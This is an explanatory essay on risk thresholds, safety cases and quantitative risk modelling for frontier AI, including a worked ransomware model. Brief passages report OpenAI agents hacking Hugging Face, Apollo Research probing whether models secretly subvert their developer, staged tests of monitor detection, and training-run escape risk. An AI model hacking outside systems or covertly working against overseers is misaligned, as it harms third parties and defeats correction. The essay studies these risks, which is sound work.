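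This distinction is a problem for advocates of AI risk thresholds, because comparing a model's risk with a threshold requires an absolute figure. An estimate might reliably show that one safeguard halves the harm and another barely changes it, without establishing whether the remaining harm is $10 million or $1 billion. Under the NRC's 1979 instructions, a regulator could have used such an estimate to choose between safeguards, but not as its main reason for allowing a release.

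### Three Mile Island and the limit on core damage

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened ten weeks after the NRC's statement. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted. Small leaks and human error were among the main dangers Rasmussen's team had identified.

Touzet and colleagues take the accident as proof that regulators needed probabilistic models, and Wellock agrees that Rasmussen's study had identified the weaknesses behind it. But the NRC applied those findings only after the accident. General Electric had already argued in the 1960s that the official list of accidents overlooked small mishaps that could turn into serious ones. Rasmussen's team added an estimate of how much such mishaps contributed to the total risk, which gave regulators a reason to prioritize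 them.

The NRC later adopted a benchmark of less than one core damage event per 10,000 reactor-years. Nuclear risk analysts work at three levels: the frequency of core damage, the chance that radiation then escapes, and the harm to people and the environment. The benchmark applies to the first level, which requires the fewest assumptions. Even the nuclear industry's best-known numerical limit therefore applies to an event that may lead to harm, rather than to the harm itself.

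The NRC did not issue a policy statement endorsing probabilistic assessment until 1995, twenty years after WASH-1400, and did not publish a guide for applying it until 1998. The agency still combines the numbers with engineering judgement and fixed design requirements.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, called the results of the plant owners' later studies overly optimistic. The owners had considered only damage to the core and left out the spent fuel stored in pools, which is also dangerous. The NRC had required owners to do the calculations but set no minimum standards for them. AI companies that estimated the risk of their own models would have the same freedom unless someone set such standards.

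### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation has the strictest well-known limit. Murray and colleagues cite 1988 guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. Each such failure must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

Regulators derived this figure from accident records. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of onboard systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. The regulators then assumed, for convenience, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures of this kind and divided that rate equally among them, which allows each failure to occur once per billion flight hours.

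No manufacturer can test a new aircraft for a billion flight hours, which would take a hundred aircraft flying day and night more than 1,100 years. Engineers instead calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the failure rates of parts and how those parts depend on each other. Regulators also keep some rules that ignore probability. For example, an aircraft must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off.

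AI developers lack long accident records, and they also have no agreed list of failures among which to divide a limit.

### How far the comparison holds

Engineers design the parts of reactors and aircraft and can count how often they fail, since the same type of pump may run in dozens of plants for decades. Developers train an AI model rather than assemble it, and they have no blueprint of its internal logic. Touzet and colleagues accept this difference and add that people use general-purpose models in too many settings for anyone to list every credible accident, as reactor designers tried to do.

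Misuse is difficult to model partly because attackers learn. Reactor engineers mostly did not face this problem, since a pump does not change its behaviour after they install a backup. A criminal whose first hundred phishing emails fail will write the next one differently, so an analyst who treats every email as an independent attempt with the same chance of success will underestimate the danger. Data are also scarce, because many victims do not publish details of a breach and attackers do not report their attempts.

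Cybersecurity is a closer precedent for AI misuse than nuclear power because it also involves human attackers. Insurers have pushed for estimates of cyber risk in money, and analysts produce them using Factor Analysis of Information Risk, which simulates many possible years of losses. So it is possible to put numbers on risks from human attackers. But analysts who use this method often assume that losses are independent and that extreme losses are very rare, and Touzet and colleagues warn that both assumptions can lead them to understate the worst outcomes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has similar weaknesses and probably underestimates risk where a few extreme events cause most of the damage.

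The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme certifies that a submarine's hull will stay watertight and that the vessel can recover from flooding. For certification, the Navy requires measurements, tests and other evidence that inspectors can check. It does not accept probability estimates, because nobody can verify them. Defenders of capability thresholds prefer test results to risk estimates for the same reason.

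Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements. They want AI companies to do the same, and to prove that their systems are safe from the most severe harms, whose probability they say must be zero. But Kaplan and Garrick held that safeguards can never reduce a risk to zero, and developers cannot currently prove much about how a large AI model will behave. Neither the estimates nor the proofs are strong yet for the worst harms.

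The advocates' best reply is that early reactor estimates were also poor but were useful because other people could check their assumptions. Around 1970, for example, engineers disagreed about how often a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency. All four American manufacturers said such an accident was not credible, and General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Hanauer called that figure "nonsense". Other experts put the odds between one in 100 and one in 10,000, and one consultant's estimate allowed for shared defects like the one that had already disabled the shutdown relays of a West German reactor. Critics could compare General Electric's number with the West German failure, but the claim that the accident was "not credible" was much harder to test.

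The Lewis group's criticisms of WASH-1400 were similarly specific. The group identified missing data, shared causes of failure that the WASH-1400 team could not quantify, and questionable statistics. Later analysts could work on each of these problems and check their corrections against a growing record from operating reactors.

AI risk modellers have less evidence to check their estimates against. Murray and colleagues note that AI models improve so quickly that it is hard to attribute a change in the number of attacks to any particular level of capability. They still expect some predictions to be testable. One of their risk models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per gang once AI systems can complete every task in a set of software-hacking tests, and they think security firms would notice the increase. Because ransomware attacks are common, a few years of data could expose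 a bad estimate, but for something as rare as a mass-casualty biological attack, that could take decades.

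## Positions that combine the two

Companies release new models every few months and cannot wait decades for events to confirm a risk estimate. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed that a company first state how much risk it accepts and use that limit to set its capability thresholds. The company would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They consider risk the better standard but harder to measure than capability.

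### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

After setting a risk threshold, a company builds risk models of a few key scenarios. It then looks for the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the threshold without added safeguards.

In an invented example, 20 groups try each year to cause a catastrophe with a biological weapon, and each has a 0.005% chance of succeeding. The yearly risk without AI is therefore about 0.1% (20 × 0.005%). Suppose an AI company will accept a yearly risk of up to 0.15%. If the number of groups stays the same, the risk stays within that limit as long as the company's model raises each group's chance to no more than 0.0075%. The company asks experts how likely each group would be to succeed with a model that had a given score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The experts expect a chance of 0.006% at a score of 40%, 0.0075%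 at 60% and 0.012% at 80%. The capability threshold is therefore a score of 60%, or perhaps 50% if the company wants a safety margin.

After that, staff only have to run the test in the week before a launch and don't have to estimate the number of terrorists. But the threshold is reliable only if the estimates behind it are accurate. If the model attracted ten more groups, for a total of 30, the risk would reach 0.15% (30 × 0.005%) even if no group became more likely to succeed.

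The experts may also be very unsure of the baseline. If they put each group's chance without AI anywhere between 0.001% and 0.02%, the yearly risk is between 0.02% and 0.4%. At the low end, a model could make each group 7.5 times as likely to succeed before the risk reached the limit, but at the high end the risk already exceeds the limit without the model. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may span a very broad range rather than give a clear line, and recommend thresholds with adequate margins of safety.

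Where AI adds to an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the increase rather than the total. In the example, the limit would be a rise of 0.05 percentage points a year. They want companies to state the increase in absolute terms because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. Limiting the increase keeps a high baseline from using up the whole limit, but the baseline still affects how much the model could improve each group's chance of success. With a baseline of 0.02%, the model could make each group 3.5 times as likely to succeed, but with a baseline of 0.4%, only an eighth more likely.

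A risk threshold also needs a stated scope and period. The US space industry once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch: debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, nearly the same total. If the company in the example split biological attacks into ten scenarios and allowed 0.15% for each, it would accept ten times as much risk without appearing to change its standard. A yearly limit suits business planning but could miss a weapon that takes several years to develop.

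### Why the estimates should not decide alone

Koessler and colleagues see several benefits in stating a risk threshold even while estimates are poor. A company can measure the risks from cyber attacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths. Without a common unit, it may set a strict capability threshold in one area and a lax one in another. In 2024, companies seemed to focus on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm rather than how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, for example if the people who would misuse the model cannot access it.

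A limit stated in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but gives the company a stronger reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to ask separate assessors about separate stages of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the total estimate.

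For now, they want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them. A company might keep a capability threshold that its estimates suggest is too high, because the capability has large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. If a model's estimated risk exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, rather than cancel the release. This is sensible while the estimates are weak, but it restores much of the discretion that critics of capability thresholds object to, because a company could overrule an estimate whenever the benefits seemed large enough.

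### Starting from the outcome

Meta also works backwards from harm, but without estimating how likely it is. Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 2026, lists catastrophic outcomes and describes threat scenarios that could lead to each. Meta then identifies the capabilities a model would need to contribute to a scenario, and tests for them. For example, one outcome is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss from attacks on unknown flaws in popular software. In the scenario, an AI system finds and exploits flaws that would take a team of experts a month or more to find, and does this at a much lower cost. Meta says it starts from outcomes because they change less than model capabilities do.

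For this outcome and for intrusions into company networks, Meta begins with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each, counting a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, Meta rates its cyber risk as "moderate or lower". The test is quite sensitive, because a model that succeeds on only 13% of attempts at a challenge has a 75% chance of solving it in ten independent attempts. A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally rated "high", and Meta will not deploy it until harder tests are complete. A complete, successful attack on a realistic corporate network without setting off any alarms is one result that would confirm the rating.

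Meta's general standard for a high rating is that a model "could substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning it could be "a material factor" in the outcome. This leaves as much room for judgement as OpenAI's "meaningful". Meta may deploy such a model only if safeguards reduce the risk to the moderate level. Its illustrative example for biological weapons would require the model to respond safely to at least 80% of the requests in one set of tests, and to at least 40% when testers use typical methods of getting round refusals. Like the 90% of requests blocked by the filter, these percentages alone do not show how much harm would remain, and Meta gives no probabilities for its outcomes.

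A developer can also change the consequences of a rating while keeping the outcomes much the same. In Meta's first version, from February 2025, the measure for a high rating was "Do not release" and for a critical rating "Stop". These are now "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with Mitigations". Meta also replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute" as its main standard, so a model can now receive a high rating for a smaller contribution to harm. More models may therefore need safeguards, but Meta can proceed at any rating if it judges the safeguards sufficient.

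For loss of control, Meta's outcomes are losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. Meta assumes that catastrophe would eventually follow and does not try to list the eventual harms. The nuclear limit on core damage also applies to an event that precedes the final harm, but it specifies a maximum frequency for that event.

A framework based on outcomes can cover more than sudden disasters. Raman and colleagues recommend thresholds for risks that include large-scale discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. Meta's framework covers only harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy, and the company leaves gradual ones to other internal processes.

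Without likelihoods, Meta cannot use its ratings to compare dangers. Meta could give a high rating to both a model that contributes substantially to financial scams and one that does so to the development of a new pathogen. Criminals attempt scams every day. Perhaps nobody would try to develop a new pathogen in a given decade, but it could kill far more people. To decide which danger deserves more of its safety budget, Meta would need at least a rough estimate of how often each scenario would occur and how much harm it would cause.

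### Bands of likelihood and severity

Rough estimates can take the form of ranges, such as a likelihood of 1–5% or a death toll of 10,000–100,000. Risk analysts call this a semi-quantitative scale. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) proposed one for AI, which Murray and colleagues describe. It is a matrix with ten levels of risk that combines severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, with likelihood. The bands are wide, because their authors designed them to span orders of magnitude. For the likelihood, an analyst multiplies three probabilities:

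P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Two experts who disagree over whether a probability is 2% or 5% can both accept a band from 1% to 10%. But uncertainty grows when an analyst multiplies bands. Suppose the probability that a model has a capability is between 10% and 100%, the probability that someone then misuses it is between 1% and 10%, and the probability that the misuse causes harm is also between 1% and 10%. Each band spans a factor of ten, so the probability of the whole scenario spans a factor of a thousand, from 0.001% to 1%.

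This is still enough for some decisions. The scenario would meet a limit of 1 in 20 and fail a limit of 1 in a million, whatever the exact figures. But the range includes the 0.15% limit from the earlier example, so it cannot show whether the risk is below that limit. Bands can also hide real improvements. A safeguard that cut the chance of harm from 8% to 2% would reduce the risk by three-quarters but leave the chance in the same band.

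The formula also leaves out how often misuse happens. Someone will almost certainly use a capable model for phishing, so the second probability is close to 100% whether criminals send a thousand messages or a billion. Murray and colleagues estimate a probability for each step of an attack instead of using three broad factors. They also warn that the systematic hazard search that Wisakanto and colleagues propose can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. The bands need a count of attempts beside them for common crimes, and they need to be narrower for close decisions.

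### Arguing that a system is safe

To make a safety case, a company starts with the claim it wants to defend, for instance that a model is safe enough for public release. It then divides this into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Companies in aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues recommend that AI developers use them to carry out the plans in their safety frameworks. According to Murray and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use safety cases. Anthropic now also publishes risk reports.

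A risk model of a ransomware attack on a hospital would trace events from the attackers' first use of an AI model to the harm to patients. A safety case about the same danger would set out an argument that the model is safe enough to release. The developer might claim that the model refuses to help with attacks, that its refusals withstand attempts to get round them, and that monitoring catches the remaining misuse. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as a report from a red team.

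The same multiplication therefore means different things in the two methods. If an attack has ten steps and the gang has a 95% chance of succeeding at each, it completes about 60% of its attacks (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). If a safety case depends on ten claims and reviewers are 95% confident in each, they can be only about 60% confident that all ten are true. To be 95% confident in the whole case, they would need to be about 99.5% confident in each claim. A claim can be false without anyone coming to harm, so 60% confidence in a case does not imply a 40% chance of disaster.

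The 60% figure also assumes that the claims are independent. If all ten rest on the same test results, they may all be true or all be false together, and confidence in the whole argument could be as high as 95%. If no two claims could be false at once, it would be only 50%. Confidence also depends on whether the argument needs every claim to be true. Suppose refusals alone would make the model safe enough, and so would monitoring alone. If reviewers are 90% confident in each and the two are independent, they can be 99% confident that at least one works.

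Murray and colleagues accept that this difficulty partly applies to their own method, but they believe that ranges and simulation still let them make claims with high confidence. They see the two methods as complementary. A risk model could support a safety case's claim that the company has identified all the key hazards and estimated their risks.

A safety case also needs a standard for "safe enough". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats the phrase as equivalent to "does not pose unacceptable risk". Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as an argument that a system is "acceptably safe" in a given context. Both definitions assume a limit on risk, which the company must state before a reviewer can judge whether the evidence shows the risk is within it.

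The online discussion *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises the concern that people asked to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons to believe it instead of assessing the risk objectively. In the same discussion, the researcher Joshua Clymer expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. He says that working on them drew his attention to failures that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to happen in use. An argument that relies only on clean test results can miss such failures. For example, if a model fails dangerously once in a million tasks, a company that runs 10,000 tests has a 99% chance of seeing no failure. If customers then give the model 100 million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

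### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and receives rewards for good results. The proposal followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

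The guidelines cover training the model to behave as intended, containing it in an isolated environment, and monitoring what it does. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, pointed out that the guidelines do not cover how staff or customers use a finished model.

The procedure gives people a formal role in challenging the safety case. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team must write a dissent that looks for gaps in the case and independently assesses the risk. The training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert during training, the run pauses automatically. If staff discover a problem that could invalidate the safety case,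 such as a new security flaw, they must start a plan to pause every affected run.

The blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that full implementation would put developers "miles ahead of where we are today", but doubted whether it would be enough. The dissent addresses the worry about motivated reasoning by making someone outside the training team responsible for finding faults, but it would be more useful with numbers. If the training team put the chance of an escape during the run at 1 in 1,000 and the dissenter put it at 1 in 20, the leaders would know how far apart the two estimates were. They would still need a limit to decide whether even 1 in 1,000 was too high.

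In November, OpenAI engaged four outside organisations for assessments to complement its safety cases. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reported that one of them, Apollo Research, plans to examine four claims about whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against the company. The claims are that training did not reward such subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

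If reviewers were 90% confident in each claim and the claims were independent, they could be about 66% confident in all four. But the claims are closely connected. A lack of observed attempts during internal use means little if the monitors could not have detected them. OpenAI could estimate how much the monitors miss by staging 100 attempts and counting how many are caught. If the monitors caught 95, reviewers could use a 95% detection rate in the safety case, although a model that was trying to hide might be harder to catch than the staged attempts.

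## How a quantitative risk model is built

Murray and colleagues build a risk model in six steps. An analyst:

1. chooses which scenarios to model
2. breaks each scenario into quantities
3. estimates those quantities for attackers who do not use AI
4. picks risk indicators, which are measurable signs of what an AI model can do
5. asks experts how each quantity would change as the indicators rise
6. combines the answers into an estimate of the total harm, with a range.

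Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this method to nine kinds of cyber attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They published the full working for the baseline of one, in which a criminal gang steals a small firm's files, locks the originals and demands a ransom.

### Choosing the scenarios

Murray and colleagues describe each scenario by its actor, target and method of attack. They classify actors on a five-level scale from RAND, from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They take targets from official lists of critical industries, and methods from records of real attempts to use AI in cyber attacks. Combining these actors, targets and methods gives 560 possible scenarios, far too many to model.

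To shorten the list, the analysts dropped combinations that were nearly identical to others or unrealistic, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence target. They also dropped those in which they expected AI to make little difference, and they favoured attacks that had been common in the past. The nine remaining scenarios range from email fraud by hobbyists to espionage by a leading state. Four of them form two pairs. In one pair, the same kind of gang attacks a small company in one scenario and a large company in the other, so the analysts can see whether AI helps gangs take on better-defended victims.

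This selection favours familiar attacks over new ones. Murray and colleagues think this may be justified because they look only 12 months ahead and expect entirely new attacks to make up little of the risk in that period. They also measure all harm in dollars, although an attack on a power plant or hospital could kill people.

Each scenario has to be narrow enough for an expert to picture. In the small-firm scenario, the victim has about 75 to 250 employees and yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million, and the gang has about ten members. An estimate for this scenario therefore covers only a small part of the harm from ransomware, and a smaller part of the harm from all cyber attacks.

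### The four quantities

The expected damage from a scenario in one year is the product of four quantities:

R = N × A × P × D

Here N is the number of actors, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from each success. N and A are separate because AI could affect them in different ways, by making the crime easy enough to attract new gangs or by letting existing gangs work faster. If 10 gangs each make 200 attempts a year, doubling either number would give 4,000 attempts, but an expert would look for different evidence of each change.

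The analysts split P further into the steps of the attack. They start from ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 objectives, such as getting into a network. They keep an objective as a step only if failing at it would stop the whole attack. For the small-firm scenario, they leave out three objectives because the gang could manage without them or because other steps already account for them.

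The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step:

P = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₂) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(s₂ | s₁) is the chance that the second step succeeds given that the first did. A gang reaches a step only after succeeding at every earlier one, so experts need only assume that the previous step succeeded.

This condition can change the answer a great deal. Suppose half of all firms are careless and half are careful, and an attack has two steps. A gang succeeds at each step 90% of the time against a careless firm and 10% of the time against a careful one. Averaged across all firms, it succeeds at each step 50% of the time, and multiplying the two averages gives 25%. But most firms that fail to stop the first step are careless, so a gang that passes the first step has an 82% chance at the second. The correct chance that the whole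 attack succeeds is 50% × 82%, or 41%.

Some steps have parts of their own, and the analysts combine these in one of three ways. Suppose a step has two parts, with independent chances of success of 40% and 30%:

- If the gang needs both, its chance is 12% (0.4 × 0.3).
- If either is enough and the gang can try both, its chance is 58% (0.4 + 0.3 − 0.12).
- If either is enough but the gang can try only one, its chance is between 30% and 40%, depending on how often gangs choose each.

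Splitting a scenario into smaller steps makes each one easier to estimate and shows where attacks tend to fail. But dividing a stage of an attack into specific methods leaves out any that the analyst didn't list, which an expert estimating the whole stage could allow for. Experts may also imagine different methods for different steps, so that their combined estimates describe no attack that could really happen. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting once an expert can estimate a step and the model includes the different ways AI could help with it. For attacks by states, whose methods are often unknown, they keep the steps broad.

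They also treat each step as either a success or a failure. A gang that steals a firm's files but fails to lock them counts as having failed, even though the firm may still have to pay for the clean-up.

### Ransomware against small firms without AI

The baseline is the risk when attackers do not use AI, or use AI too weak to help them. Murray and colleagues estimated it from police and government reports, surveys by security companies and published cases, mostly from the two or three years before their study.

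Nobody publishes the number of gangs that fit the scenario, so the analysts estimated it from the number of affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks using ransomware supplied by others. They assumed about 700 affiliates worldwide, of which about 200 were skilled groups of around ten people. They estimated that 40% of these groups attacked firms of the right size, which left 80, and that 40% of those both stole and locked files, which left 32. About 29% of ransomware attacks begin with the kind of break-in the scenario covers, which reduced the estimate to about 10. They got 1 with lower assumptions and 40 with higher ones.

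The analysts estimated the number of attempts per year in three ways. A ten-person gang had enough working time for about 150. An estimate based on recorded successful attacks gave about 350, and a gang that needed one ransom payment a month would have to make about 400. The analysts gave most weight to working time and chose 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

The estimate of 350 assumes that each gang member accounts for three or four successful attacks a year, or about 35 for a gang of ten. The finished baseline has only about 13 per gang. Some of the affiliates in the records may be whole gangs rather than single people, so even 13 could be too high.

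For the chance of success, the analysts assumed that the gang always finds a suitable victim and obtains the tools it needs. Nine steps remain:

| Step | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run their own software there | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain wider access rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Find the valuable files | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Reach other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
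| Gather the files | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Stay in contact with their software | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Copy the files out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Lock the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |

The low and high figures are the 5th and 95th percentiles, so the analysts see a 5% chance that the true value is below the low figure and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. Multiplying the nine most likely values gives a 6.4% chance of success, even though no single step stops more than half of the gangs that reach it.

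The damage consists of ransom and recovery costs. The average ransom payment is $550,000, but only about 30% of victims pay, so the average over all successful attacks is $165,000. Recovery, including lost business and staff time, costs another $650,000. This brings the total to $815,000, about 80% of which is recovery. The ransom figure already includes the chance of payment, so including that chance again among the steps would count it twice.

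The baseline risk is therefore:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $815,000 ≈ $104 million a year

This corresponds to about 128 successful attacks. Murray and colleagues give $102 million, because they round the damage to $0.8 million.

The modellers checked the result against what is known about criminals' income. In the model, each gang takes about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs. If all of the roughly 3,000 assumed affiliates earned about as much, ransoms worldwide would total around $600 million a year. One published estimate for 2024 was $813 million. This suggests that the ransom part of the baseline is roughly the right size, but it does not test the recovery costs, which make up most of the total.

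An outside expert reviewed the baseline for each scenario. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad figures, Murray and colleagues changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert and wrote false reasons for the changes. The expert objected to all three. One change cut the chance of gathering the files from 90% to 25%, and he said he did not expect that step to hold attackers up much. The result is encouraging, but the test was small and the expert knew beforehand that some of the figures might be false.

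### From test scores to estimates

To estimate uplift, the analysts need evidence of how much a given AI model would help the gang. The most direct evidence would come from an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it. But such studies are expensive, and each applies only to the model tested. Reports of real incidents involving AI are still too rare to support statistics. Murray and colleagues therefore use benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that anyone can run cheaply on each new model.

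A suitable benchmark has tasks that resemble the steps of an attack and that researchers accept as a good measure. It also has tasks that current models cannot do, because a test that every model passes cannot show whether the next model is more capable. The tasks must also range from easy to hard, so that the hardest one a model can do indicates its overall level.

Murray and colleagues chose two cyber benchmarks from more than 20. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions and measures the difficulty of each by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. When the analysts ran their risk models in late 2025, they took the best scores to be 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

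They then matched each quantity to one of the two benchmarks. For example, they used BountyBench for the chance of getting into a network and for the number of gangs. Some matches are poor, such as using Cybench for the size of the ransom, which they acknowledge has little to do with either benchmark.

The analysts asked experts to estimate each quantity, because no formula can turn a benchmark score into a number of gangs. For each quantity, they chose about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they asked what the quantity would be if the gang had full use of an AI model and that task was the hardest the model could do reliably, meaning more than nine times out of ten. The experts had to consider both the model's skill at the task and what else such a model could probably do.

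Suppose an expert thinks the chance of getting into the network would be 62% with a model at the second level and 70% with one at the third. An analyst can then estimate a 66% chance for a model halfway between those levels. Once the experts have given estimates for every level, the analyst can use a new model's scores to estimate its risk without consulting the experts again.

Asking specialists for numbers in a structured way is known as expert elicitation. The analysts followed a procedure called the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

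- **Investigate.** Each expert studies the risk model alone, makes a first set of estimates and writes down the reasons.
- **Discuss.** The experts compare their answers, concentrating on those that differ most. People with a strong record in forecasting led this discussion and questioned the experts' reasoning.
- **Estimate.** Each expert makes a second set of estimates alone. Nobody has to agree with the group or change an answer.
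- **Aggregate.** The analysts combine the second set.

For each estimate, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. An expert might give a range of 40% to 80%, a best guess of 60%, and 80% confidence in the range. People who have to produce a range for a fixed level of confidence, such as 90%, tend to make it too narrow. The IDEA protocol is meant to reduce this error by having experts choose the range first and then state their confidence in it.

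Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. In each round, each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels, giving 50 estimates. The analysts did not ask about steps whose baseline chance of success was already at least 85%, since AI could hardly improve them. The panel covered only the small-firm scenario, and an AI model simulating five invented experts supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios.

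### Combining the estimates

The $104 million baseline uses only the most likely value of each quantity. The most likely number of gangs is 10, but the true number could be 40 and can't be below zero, so the average of all the possibilities is above 10.

For quantities such as the number of gangs, the analysts use the PERT distribution, a curve that statisticians first used to estimate how long tasks would take. It needs a lowest possible value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest possible value *b*, and its mean is:

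mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If the lowest possible number of gangs is 1 and the highest is 40, the mean is (1 + 40 + 40) / 6, or 13.5. Treating the low and high figures for every quantity in the same way gives these results:

| Quantity | Most likely value | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 13.5 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 229 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 5.7% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $918,000 |
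| Damage per year | $104 million | $162 million |

The estimate rises by more than half, although the most likely values have not changed. The chance of success falls slightly, because the values for several steps can fall further below the most likely value than they can rise above it. The other three quantities can rise further than they can fall, and this has a larger effect on the estimate.

The $162 million figure is approximate because the calculation uses the 5th and 95th percentiles as absolute limits. The analysts instead set the limits of each PERT curve so that the experts' ranges fit inside it, which would further raise the mean number of gangs. For probabilities, they use an ordinary beta distribution, a flexible curve limited to values between 0 and 100%.

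A decision-maker also needs to know how far the total might be from the mean. Multiplying all the low figures together gives about $29,000 a year, and multiplying all the high ones gives about $16 billion. This range is far too wide, because the total would reach either end only if every estimate were wrong in the same direction at once. If the 13 ranges in the calculation were independent, the chance that all 13 true values were below their low figures would be about 1 in 80 quadrillion.

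Monte Carlo simulation gives a more realistic range. A computer draws a random value for each quantity, picking more likely values more often, and multiplies them. One draw might have 4 gangs making 310 attempts each, with a 2.5% chance of success and $1.1 million in damage per success, for a total of $34 million. The next might have 25 gangs, 180 attempts each, a 9% chance of success and $900,000 in damage per success, for a total of about $365 million. Murray and colleagues drew 100,000 samples for their published estimates. If 5,000 of 100,000 totals exceed a certain amount, the estimated chance that expected yearly damage exceeds that amount is 5%.

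This describes the average year. The simulation reflects the experts' uncertainty about that average but leaves out chance variation from year to year.

When several experts have given estimates, the computer picks one at random for each draw and takes every value from that person. Suppose one expert expects 10 gangs with a 5% chance of success and another expects 40 gangs with a 20% chance. If each gang makes 200 attempts, the first expects 100 successful attacks a year and the second expects 1,600, for an average of 850. If the computer instead picked an expert separately for each value, half of the draws would pair one expert's number of gangs with the other's chance of success. The average would fall to 625, and half of the totals would match neither expert's estimate.

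The analysts organise these quantities in a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows showing which uncertain quantities depend on which. In the ransomware model, arrows run from the benchmark scores to the quantities the experts estimated, and from there to the yearly damage. When an analyst enters a new model's scores, the computer updates everything that depends on them. The scores can also be uncertain. If there is a 60% chance that a model is at a level where a step succeeds 50% of the time, and a 40% chance that it is at the next level, where the figure is 70%, the network uses the weighted average, 58%, as the step's chance of success.

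Murray and colleagues preferred a network to the fault trees and event trees of nuclear engineering because a network can also show shared causes, such as a gang's skill, which affects every step. They kept their first networks simple and left out many such links. In these networks, for instance, a higher chance of success does not lead more gangs to join in, although the researchers would expect it to in reality.

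### Measuring uplift and dividing the credit

Suppose an AI model raises the gang's chance of running its own software on the victim's network from 50% to 75% and changes nothing else. Using the most likely values, the chance of a successful attack rises from 6.4% to 9.6%, and the yearly damage rises from $104 million to $156 million. Because the risk model multiplies its quantities, a 50% increase in any one of them raises the yearly damage by 50%.

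Help can make the most difference at steps that usually fail. Perfect help with this step could double the damage, but with gathering the files, which already succeeds 90% of the time, it could increase the damage by only 11%. Even if the gang never failed at any of the nine steps, it would succeed only about 16 times as often as before, whereas the number of gangs and the number of attempts have no such limit.

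AI will usually change several quantities at once. Suppose it helps with this step and also raises the number of gangs from 10 to 12 and the attempts by each from 200 to 220. Yearly damage then rises by $102 million, to $206 million. The amount attributed to the better chance of success depends on the order in which the analyst makes the changes. It is $52 million if the analyst changes the chance of success first, and $69 million if the analyst changes it last, when more gangs are already making more attempts.

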